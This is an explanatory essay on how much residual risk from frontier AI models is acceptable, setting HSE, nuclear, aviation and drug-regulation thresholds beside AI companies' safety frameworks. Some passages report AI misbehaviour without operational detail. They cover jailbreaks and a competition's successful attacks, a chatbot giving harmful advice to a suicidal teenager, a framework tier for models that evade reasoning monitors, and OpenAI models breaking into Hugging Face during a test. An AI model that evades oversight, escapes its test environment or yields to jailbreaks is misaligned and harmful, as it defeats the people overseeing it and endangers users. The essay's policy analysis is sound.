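# Can every AI system be made safe enough for public use, and by what threshold?

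## What does "safe enough for the public" mean?

Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (24 November 2026) that many employees of the two companies doubt their employers can safely release the strongest models they have built. The report is based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, which included whether to train new models at all.

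Developers train the AI models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude on very large amounts of data, after which the models can write, program, translate and reason about many subjects. The most capable models of their time are called frontier models. Since OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside programmers in 2020, the industry has mostly assumed, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* puts it, that a company can responsibly release a model if it tests the model thoroughly and equips it with safety measures. Whether that is true of every model depends on what "safe enough" means, and people on both sides of the debate use the phrase loosely.

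### Risk and the words around it

Safety engineers have a settled vocabulary for this. A *harm* is an injury or loss to somebody, such as a child drowning in a public swimming pool or a swimmer slipping on the tiles and breaking a wrist. Each harm has a *likelihood*, which is how often people should expect it (per visit or per year, for example), and a *severity*, which is how bad it is when it happens. *Risk* combines the two. Even if broken wrists are a hundred times as common as drownings, drowning may still be the larger risk because a death is so much worse. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards, defines risk in these terms, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies the definition to AI.

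A *safeguard* is anything that lowers the chance or the size of a harm. The town can make the pool shallower, fence it and hire a lifeguard, or put up a sign about running. Guide 51 ranks safe design first, then guards, then information for users, because guards can fail and people may ignore signs. AI developers have rough counterparts to these measures. They can keep dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, run filters and monitors around it, restrict who gets an account, and publish rules of use.

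The risk left after all that is the *residual risk*. No pool with water in it is free of risk, so "safe" has to mean that the residual risk is low enough, and somebody has to state how much the town will accept. An *acceptance criterion* is that limit, stated in advance. For example, the town might decide that the pool may open only if the council expects fewer than one drowning in ten million visits (an invented figure). Setting the limit beforehand matters because a council that sees its risk estimate first can choose a limit that allows any pool to open.

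That invented rule is an example of a *risk threshold*, a stated maximum for the likelihood of a harm of a given severity. AI developers mostly use *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a developer requires stronger safeguards. The town would be doing the same if it required a lifeguard at every pool deeper than 1.5 metres. Depth is easy to measure and is related to drowning, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many people will drown. Ziosi and colleagues object to capability thresholds for much the same reason.

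*Marginal risk* is the risk that a system adds to a baseline, such as the tools people already have. If the town's children already swim in an unguarded lake, the pool may add little danger, or even reduce it. But baselines change. Some developers compare a new model with their own previous one or with a competitor's, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that under such comparisons the total risk can rise unnoticed because each increase looks small.

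### What changes when anyone can use it

A pool that is acceptable at a club for adult swimmers can be unacceptable as a town pool with the gate open all night. Broad public use of an AI model changes the risk in a similar way, for several reasons.

The simplest of these is the number of uses. A harm that occurs once in a million conversations would probably never appear in a small trial. At a hypothetical hundred million conversations a day, it would occur about a hundred times a day, even though the likelihood per conversation is the same. An acceptance criterion therefore has to specify its unit, because a product with enough users can meet a limit per use and still exceed a limit per year.

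The developer also does not know what all these people want. Under Guide 51, the maker of a product should write down its intended use. This is manageable for a kettle, but a general-purpose model has no short list of uses. Other companies adapt it and build it into their own products, so the original developer may know nothing about the people who end up using it. Good risk management would also cover what the standards call reasonably foreseeable misuse, but Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

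Some users will try to defeat the safeguards on purpose. They can reword a request until they find a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse, and then share it with others. For a product open to everyone, the relevant figure is therefore closer to the success rate of the most persistent attacker than to the rate at which an average user gets such help by accident. In one public competition, contestants produced over 60,000 successful attacks on models from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. This count is evidence that weaknesses were plentiful across the industry, but it doesn't give a success rate, so it doesn't show that each weakness was easy to find.

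The public includes children and people in crisis. In April 2025, a 16-year-old died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The logs contained harmful advice from the model and 1,275 mentions of suicide, spread over many chats. Whatever part the conversations played in the death, the case shows a gap in testing that Ziosi and colleagues highlight: developers test many safeguards on short exchanges, but some of the worst harm builds up slowly across exchanges that might each look tolerable alone.

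Some uses also go untested. Language models tend to be less safe in languages with little written material to train on, so a model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply with it in a language that no tester tried. People may find such a gap by accident, just by writing in their own language.

### Does safety belong to the model or to the setting?

Nearly everything in the last few paragraphs is about the public and how it uses a model. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use facts like these to argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can meaningfully ask whether a model is safe without specifying the setting in which people will use it.

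Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks a recipient into clicking a harmful link. The text of such an email is ordinary and might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment or the web page behind the link, and the model that writes the email has access to neither. To ensure that a model never writes phishing emails, a developer would therefore have to stop it from writing any emails, which would also block marketing and most other office work.

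Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in biology. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, and the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. To guarantee that a model never helped, developers would have to make it refuse all bioengineering requests. Disinformation is even harder to block, because a model that never produced a false sentence could still summarise true news stories for someone who then frames them misleadingly. They cite research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

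So a model that has to judge requests without their context will help some attackers and turn away many harmless users. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the defence where attacks reach their targets, which for phishing means email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They also think a company can spot a bad actor more easily by reviewing an account after hundreds of queries than by judging each query as it arrives.

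The argument is mainly about misuse, and its authors think it applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. They also exempt a few kinds of output that are wrong whatever anyone does with them, such as sexual abuse imagery of children. They originally exempted intimate images made without consent too. A reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person depicted has consented, so they removed the example because it fits their main argument better than the exception.

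Setting can also make a powerful model harmless. The essay *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes a hypothetical system whose only possible outputs are "hot dog" and "not hot dog". The model's capability hardly matters, because the engineer has restricted it to labeling pictures.

Cullen O'Keefe's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. That seems right, but it leaves open what to do about the strongest models if their abilities are dangerous in almost any open setting.

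Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that safety depends on the setting also applies to unrestricted public access, which is a hard setting because the developer knows neither who the users are nor what they want. One example is a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. A company that runs it on its own code can repair the flaws. If everyone has access, some users will attack instead, and the model often cannot tell the two groups apart, for the same reason that it cannot recognise a phishing email. Phishing is bearable because one email does limited damage and scanners have had a couple of decades to improve, but a flaw that no defender knows about has no patch. When the possible harm is severe and the outside defences are thin, someone who accepts the premise can still conclude that this model should not be open to everyone, though Narayanan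 and Kapoor do not draw that conclusion.

Anthropic faced roughly this case in April 2026, when it withheld its model Mythos Preview from the public until it had safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, said that Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" that even the best human bug hunters would struggle to find, and could write the code to exploit them. These are a developer's claims about its own product, so they deserve some caution. Still, they fit poorly with the 2024 essay, which reported that openly published models added little marginal risk in automated vulnerability detection.

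Both assessments may have been correct at the time. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted testers to watch for models that could automate a complex attack from start to finish, so that defenders would have early warning. A finding of low marginal risk applies to the models assessed, and the assessment has to be repeated when much stronger models arrive.

### Three questions that people run together

Much of the argument about releasing AI systems goes wrong because people answer one question with evidence about another. The three questions are whether safeguards can make the risk low enough, whether anyone can show that they have, and who may decide what counts as low enough.

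Whether safeguards can bring a given model's residual risk in public use below a given threshold is a question of fact, even if nobody knows the answer. In an essay on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he believes "it is possible to build AI safely" and that the company would stop if it ever came to think otherwise, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. His belief is about AI as a whole, so a particular model could still be too dangerous to release. In the same essay, he announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model, partly to improve its security.

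Showing that the risk is low enough is a separate problem. A commenter on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), gives the example of a metal rod in a car. With the same rod, the car is equally safe whether the rod meets a safety standard or no such standard exists. The commenter still thinks it would be unwise to use the rod without a standard, presumably because the builder would have much less reason to trust it.

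An AI model could likewise be safe enough although nobody can demonstrate it, and a failure to demonstrate safety does not prove danger. But whoever approves a release can judge only by the evidence. One proposed way of presenting that evidence is the *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Ziosi and colleagues caution that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks, and that relying on them for a technology with so many poorly understood hazards may create false confidence. When the evidence is incomplete, the burden of proof decides whether a model is withheld because its developer has not shown that it is safe or released because critics have not shown that it is dangerous.

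Evidence cannot settle who gets to set the limit. Two people may agree that a pool will have one drowning in ten million visits and still disagree about whether to open it, and more measurement will not resolve that. The pool is an easier case than AI because most of the people at risk have chosen to swim. Someone who loses money to an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model, so its users' consent does not cover the harm.

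Developers currently write most of these criteria themselves. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes Amodei's proposal for a law under which government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models and a regulator could ban the release of any that proved too dangerous. A week before Amodei's essay, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a common framework for managing AI risk within a year. Business Standard reports that the framework would include shared approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. A regulator with the power to ban a model would still need an acceptance criterion.

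## How do other technologies set an acceptable level of risk?

Regulators of factories, reactors, aircraft and medicines have used acceptance criteria for decades. Some criteria are numbers and others are procedures, but all depend on some idea of how much risk people will accept. Researchers have tried to find that out by looking at what risks people already tolerate and by asking them.

### What people already put up with

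In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, proposed estimating acceptable risk from accident records. He assumed that society reaches an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and costs through trial, error and correction. If so, once a country's death rate from driving or flying has settled, it is roughly the rate the country accepts, and planners can use it to judge a new technology.

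Starr estimated the risk of death and the monetary value of the benefit for a range of activities, and found three rough patterns. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from things they choose to do, such as skiing, than from things imposed on them, such as preservatives in food. Acceptable risk also seemed to grow with the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could carry eight times the risk. Finally, people seemed to judge other risks against the death rate from disease, perhaps without knowing it.

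Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated Starr's calculations with his data. Part of the third-power rule came from miners' wages, which rose with the danger of the work. But miners would earn a wage even in a perfectly safe mine. When Otway and Cohen subtracted two dollars an hour to account for that base wage, the third-power curve became roughly a straight line.

The curve for imposed risks had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them (natural disasters, which bring no benefit) arbitrarily. Without that point, risk rose with the sixth power of benefit. For voluntary risks, the best fit was benefit to the power of 1.8. The two fitted curves cross, so the data don't support a fixed gap between voluntary and imposed risks. Otway and Cohen still agreed that choice and control matter a good deal.

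Otway and Cohen object more generally that accident records show how many people died, but not what people knew or believed about the danger when they accepted it. Preferences may also change as technology changes society. Starr had added caveats to his figures, but Otway and Cohen complained that people who cited the figures often left the caveats out.

### What people say they want

In a 1978 study called "How safe is safe enough?", Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants also judged what level of risk would be acceptable for each, and rated nine qualities of each risk, such as whether people take it voluntarily.

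The participants thought that most current risks were too high, which is a problem for Starr's method because it assumes that society has already found roughly the right balance between risk and benefit. They also saw little connection between an activity's risk and its benefit. But the level of risk they called acceptable rose with the benefit, much as Starr had claimed.

In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reviewed this study and the many that followed it. Voluntariness was only one of several influences, along with familiarity, control, fairness, knowledge and the potential for catastrophe. Experts' judgments of risk follow the number of deaths per year. Laypeople can also estimate yearly deaths reasonably well, but they mean more than that by "risk". The more dread a hazard evokes, the more strictly they want governments to regulate it.

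Asking people has its own weaknesses. Seventy-six members of one civic group are too narrow a sample to represent the public, and people answering a questionnaire don't have to pay for the safety they ask for, as they would when buying a safer car. Slovic and colleagues also report harsher criticism, including Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky's argument that such studies ignore the social processes that determine which dangers a society fears. Otway and Kerry Thomas thought the arguments about risk were really about which institutions may legitimately decide and who ends up with the hazards. Slovic and colleagues answered that knowing how people think about risk can inform policy even if it cannot settle every question.

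Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, expressed doubt about identifying a "socially acceptable" threshold. Regulators had to choose their limits anyway.

### A ceiling, and a duty below it

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions. HSE will rule out an unacceptable risk whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. A broadly acceptable risk is about as small as the ones people ignore in daily life. A tolerable risk lies between the two, and people put up with it for the sake of jobs, electricity or cheaper goods, provided that the operator assesses it properly, reviews it periodically and keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.

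HSE sets the upper boundary for workers at a one in 1,000 chance of death per year. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the boundary is one in 10,000. The public's limit is ten times stricter, a much smaller gap than Starr's factor of 1,000. HSE considers a yearly risk below one in a million broadly acceptable for both groups. By comparison, a person's chance of dying from any cause is about one in 100 per year, averaged over a lifetime.

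HSE says that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work, far below the limit. HSE sometimes acts even when the average risk is very low. Domestic gas killed about one person in 1.5 million per year in the late 1990s, but HSE still took action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks, because they were putting their tenants at greater risk.

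The duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) therefore largely determines how much risk is acceptable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where a major chemical accident could happen, reduces this duty to two questions for the operator: what more can I do, and why have I not done it? Cost is a valid reason for not doing more only if it is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE has since withdrawn this guidance, but its figures still show how the test works.

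Suppose a new valve would prevent an expected 0.01 deaths per year for 20 years, or 0.2 deaths in all. The guidance's 2008 value for each death avoided was about £1.65 million, so the valve's benefit is worth about £330,000. If the site's risk is barely above the broadly acceptable level, the operator might have to pay roughly that much. The operator has to pay more for the same reduction if the risk is closer to the upper limit. One suggested maximum in the guidance is ten times the benefit, which would be £3.3 million here.

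### When many people could die at once

A limit on each person's risk doesn't distinguish between a plant that might kill its neighbours one at a time and a plant that might kill the whole street in one explosion. To tell them apart, safety engineers use a societal risk curve, or FN-curve, which shows how often to expect an accident that kills N or more people, for each number N.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at a large industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. This limit comes from a political judgment about one place, Canvey Island, an area on the Thames with several hazardous installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger there, and after some improvements ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable. HSE warns that the limit may not be valid for very different risks,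 such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

To get from one point to a whole curve, somebody has to choose a slope. The chemical-site guidance assumes that the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, which gives a straight line with a slope of −1 when both scales are logarithmic. Fifty deaths multiplied by one in 5,000 is 0.01, so the highest tolerable frequency of accidents with N or more deaths is 0.01 divided by N:

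| Deaths in one accident | Highest tolerable frequency |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | once in 1,000 years |
| 50 or more | once in 5,000 years |
| 200 or more | once in 20,000 years |
| 1,000 or more | once in 100,000 years |

Two accidents are possible at a hypothetical site. A fire would kill 10 people and happens once in 2,000 years on average, and a gas release would kill 200 and happens once in 10,000 years. Both would kill at least 10 people, so their frequencies add up to 6 in 10,000 per year, which is below the limit of 10 in 10,000. The site also passes at 50 deaths, because only the gas release would kill that many, and it is half as frequent as the limit allows. But at 200 deaths the limit is once in 20,000 years, and the gas release is twice as frequent as that. The operator would have to halve its frequency or reduce the number of people it would kill.

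The slope is a value judgment too. A steeper line would treat one accident with 100 deaths as worse than 100 accidents with one death each, as many people do. Slovic and colleagues doubted that any formula based only on deaths could capture an accident's effect on society. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania caused no immediate deaths, yet it greatly changed the nuclear industry. Their explanation is that people also treat an accident as information about future trouble.

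### Reactors and aircraft

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its limit by comparing the risk from nuclear plants with other dangers. Its 1986 policy statement set the general goal that individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported. Two numerical objectives make this goal more precise. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

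If other accidents kill about one American in 2,000 each year (a round figure for illustration), the first objective allows about one prompt death per year among two million people living near reactors. Many industry commenters had wanted a limit of 1 percent instead. The statement was not a regulation, but the NRC says it influenced later regulatory decisions.

Reactor accidents are too rare to show directly whether a plant meets such a goal, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of its parts. The results can change a lot when the risk is recalculated. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group critical of these calculations, gives the example of Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. The first calculations put the chance of an accident at Watts Bar at roughly 13 times that at Sequoyah, but after some recalculation the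 gap shrank to a factor of two. The group adds that a backup shutdown system on General Electric reactors has been much less reliable in practice than calculated.

The best-known limit in aviation is one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites this figure from guidance that the US Federal Aviation Administration issued in 1988.

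Engineers usually explain aviation's one-in-a-billion limit with a short calculation. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. For new aircraft to do no worse, all their system failures together may cause at most one serious accident per ten million hours. Engineers assume that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divide this allowance equally among them, so each may occur at most once per billion hours.

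A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so manufacturers can't test a prototype for that long and have to argue that it is safe largely from its design. If an aircraft needs only one of three independent systems, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But this calculation doesn't hold if a single fire or software error can disable all three.

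### Medicines

Drug regulators ask whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its harms for the patients who would take it, rather than setting a single numerical limit on risk. The answer depends on the disease and the alternative treatments. Regulators may approve a cancer drug that makes most patients ill, but they would not approve a hay fever tablet with the same side effects.

Thalidomide shows how much a drug's acceptable risk depends on its use. Around 1960, doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused severe defects in thousands of babies. In 1998 the US regulator approved the drug for a painful complication of leprosy. Doctors, pharmacies and patients had to register, and women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests.

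Drug regulators also expect to learn more about a drug after approving it. A side effect that strikes one patient in 50,000 will probably not appear in a trial with 3,000 people, so regulators collect reports once the drug is on sale and can restrict or withdraw it. Because they set no fixed numerical limit on acceptable risk, outsiders find it harder to check whether a regulator has been consistent.

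### How much of this works for AI?

Each of these systems depends on some mix of failure data, a limited range of uses, a stable design and a regulator independent of the manufacturer. Frontier AI falls short on all four, to differing degrees.

AI developers have plenty of data on everyday failures such as false statements, but very little on the severe harms that a risk limit would mainly cover. Reactor engineers can at least build up an estimate from the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but a trained model has no such parts. Koessler and colleagues judged estimates of AI risk to be "still highly unreliable", and given the 13-fold gap between two reactors of the same design, AI estimates are unlikely to do better. Misuse makes estimation harder still. A valve wears out at much the same rate whatever people know about it, but thousands of people can try a jailbreak the day after somebody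 publishes it, and last month's failure rate may then be useless.

Without a bounded use, it is hard even to define whose risk to calculate. HSE uses a hypothetical person in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as someone who lives at a certain spot near a plant or works exactly forty hours a week with a chemical. A few such people will usually cover a factory, but they would not cover a general-purpose model, whose abilities, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, depend on how people prompt it and which tools and other systems they connect to it. If HSE hesitates to extend its curve from chemical plants to sports stadiums, extending it to AI models needs a good deal of justification.

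Developers also replace frontier AI models much faster than airliner designs change. An airliner can fly for decades in much the same form, so experience with it accumulates. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the lack of a stable scientific consensus to the pace of change in AI. They also find that existing AI risk standards mostly address narrow systems, which came before today's general-purpose models.

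A legislature could create the missing regulator. Until one does, a company that fails to meet its own criterion can often rewrite that criterion. An independent regulator would help prevent this, but it would have no more data on rare catastrophes than the companies have.

These gaps affect numerical limits most. A society could still use a numerical limit to state what risk it would accept, and Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers use such limits to help set their capability thresholds. But without a reliable estimate of a model's risk, nobody can say with much confidence whether it is under the limit. That is true whether the limit is HSE's ceiling, the reactor goals, the aviation target or any point on a societal risk curve.

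The methods used for medicines work better. A developer can release a model to a small group first, watch for harm, widen access in steps and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, without knowing the exact probability of a disaster. But unlike most patients, the victim of an AI-assisted attack may get nothing in return for the risk. A small trial could also easily miss the one user in ten million who wants to cause a catastrophe.

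The principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) can still be applied in part to AI, because a developer can ask what more it could do and why it has not done it, even without knowing the total risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also expects companies to follow established good practice whatever the estimated risk. But HSE recognises that good practice may not exist yet for a new hazard, or may not control it well enough. This is a serious limitation for AI, because a developer could use the best safeguards available and still leave a large risk. HSE's system also sets a ceiling on risk, without which ALARP would permit any risk that nobody knows how to reduce.

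One of HSE's grounds for a ban doesn't require a precise estimate of how often harm will occur. HSE considers banning an activity when the risk is so high, and so inherently difficult to control, that nobody could be confident any reasonable measure would work in practice. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine in 1967 for this reason, because it is a potent carcinogen that passes straight from solid to vapour, which makes exposure very hard to prevent. The same test makes sense for an AI model, since a regulator can ask what grounds there are for confidence in the safeguards even when nobody can quantify the risk.

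HSE says such bans are rare, partly because technology can now control most risks. For example, pottery glazes made with raw lead once poisoned many workers. Manufacturers developed glazes that release much less lead, and British law then required potters to use them.

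## What risk do AI developers say they will accept?

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on what dangers they test for and how they respond to any they find. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve companies had kept the promise, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had never made the promise.

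The British limit for chemical sites specifies a harm and the highest frequency at which the regulator will tolerate it. AI developers usually specify the harm, but instead of a maximum frequency they use words such as "sufficient" and "acceptable", which they interpret themselves.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and doing AI research that could speed up AI development. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it could create a new kind of danger.

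OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or do all the work itself once connected to laboratory equipment. In hacking, a High model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and a Critical model finds and exploits unknown flaws across many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI's most measurable threshold is for AI research, where a model is Critical if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

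OpenAI says it won't release a model it rates High in capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a model it rates Critical, it also requires such safeguards during development, and it promises to halt further development until it has specified what the safeguards must achieve.

To decide whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's staff list the ways a release could lead to severe harm, choose safeguards against each, and specify how effective each safeguard should be. They then write a report that includes an assessment of the remaining risk. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

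This procedure is sensible, but OpenAI has not said in advance how much residual risk the group should reject. Two members could agree about the risk but disagree about whether to release the system, without either breaking a rule. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that the sections on safeguards generally leave out the level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

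OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or an economic loss in the hundreds of billions of dollars. This definition covers only a small part of what can go wrong with a public product. A teenager's suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot falls far below the threshold, as does a fraud that costs its victims a hundred million dollars. OpenAI addresses smaller harms through other policies, and in 2025 it moved political persuasion out of the framework because persuasion did not fit the definition.

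### A second framework with a lower definition of harm

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The newer document sorts models into three tiers each for hacking, weapons (including nuclear and radiological ones) and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. For hacking and biological weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 closely match the High and Critical levels. For loss of control, a Tier 2 model can do complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably avoid detection, even by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. OpenAI sets no tiers for harmful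 manipulation because it thinks monitoring a model after release handles that risk better than testing it beforehand.

The document covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Both figures are far below those in the Preparedness Framework. But they define which harms count, and neither is a limit on how likely such a harm may be. By coincidence, Britain's HSE also used 50 deaths in its limit for large industrial sites, which makes the missing figure easy to see:

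| Source of the figure | Deaths | Damage | Highest accepted frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, large industrial site | 50 or more | none given | once in 5,000 years |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | more than 50 | $1 billion | none given |
| xAI, safety framework | more than 100 | over $1 billion | none given |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars | none given |

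A company could adopt OpenAI's definition unchanged whether it accepted a one in ten or a one in ten million chance of 60 deaths next year.

OpenAI says it estimates the probability of harm from weapons, hacking and loss of control. But in the part of the document about accepting risk, it gives no probability at which it would refuse to release a model. It promises to consider the scale and probability of harm "in light of the sufficiency of implemented safeguards", and to add safety margins. If the residual risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI won't deploy the model unless further safeguards "sufficiently minimize risk". This is close to circular, because OpenAI judges whether the risk is acceptable by whether the safeguards are sufficient, and vice versa.

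Even whether a model has reached a threshold is decided by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This guards against badly designed tests, since a committee that mechanically followed a single test's score would sometimes be wrong. But outsiders cannot easily predict a holistic judgment or prove afterwards that it broke a rule.

OpenAI's approach is firmer when the company cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. It has treated such models as having crossed the threshold, even without direct evidence, and applied stronger safeguards.

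### The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the text dates from December 2023 and that OpenAI thinks it no longer fits the systems the company is building. OpenAI pointed to two recent developments in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, during a test in July, and it had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in hacking.

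The break-in exposed a weakness in any system of capability thresholds. If a company underestimates a model's abilities, the safeguards it chooses will have gaps. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The company has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20 percent more computing.

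OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by late November 2026. The entries on its *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November do not include one. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted on 1 September, rated Astra Critical in hacking but still linked to the 2025 version.

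OpenAI has changed its practice through separate announcements. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain kinds of frontier training. Ideally that documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify its practices.

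When OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026, the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before it could go to customers. It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its standards. Holding back a finished product costs money, so this is better evidence of caution than a written policy. The test at each stage was still whether the combined protections were "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access".

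### Anthropic's policy and its dropped pledge

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, set increasingly strict groups of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, for models with increasingly dangerous abilities. The third level was the strictest for which Anthropic described what safeguards against misuse had to achieve. According to Stelling and colleagues, those safeguards had to make attackers with realistic resources "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit information" that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools.

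This rule is more informative than "sufficiently minimize" because it describes an attacker and what the attacker must not get. It also allows some failures, since a jailbreak that works only occasionally does not "consistently" elicit anything. But no one can check the rule without deciding what "highly unlikely", "consistently" and "greatly" mean. Anthropic had not yet written an equivalent rule for the fourth level.

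Under the same version, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models if it could not provide the required safeguards. It replaced the policy with version 3 in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the new version dropped this promise, and that Anthropic would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company following this rule would continue even with inadequate safeguards if it were level with a competitor, which is probably when the pressure to compromise on safety is strongest.

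Version 3 relies instead on regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models and explains its ratings, using words such as "low". A reasoned report can give readers much more to examine than a threshold can, because they can look for a missing threat or a weak step in the argument. But readers can't tell from "low" whether Anthropic means one chance in a hundred or one in a million, and the difference matters greatly for a harm that could kill thousands.

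Anthropic defended its pace of work in August 2026 with a 186-page report. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, the company said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards, which it argued prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might otherwise require a pause. OpenAI announced its own pause a few days later. The two companies were building different models, so both decisions could have been right. But without a common limit on residual risk, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had better safeguards or was willing to accept more danger.

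### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm". The version of its safety framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed defined neither "heightened" nor "severe". It was more precise about theft, matching each capability level to a published standard for protecting a model from being stolen. The company called its misalignment levels exploratory, so it attached no explicit acceptance criteria to them.

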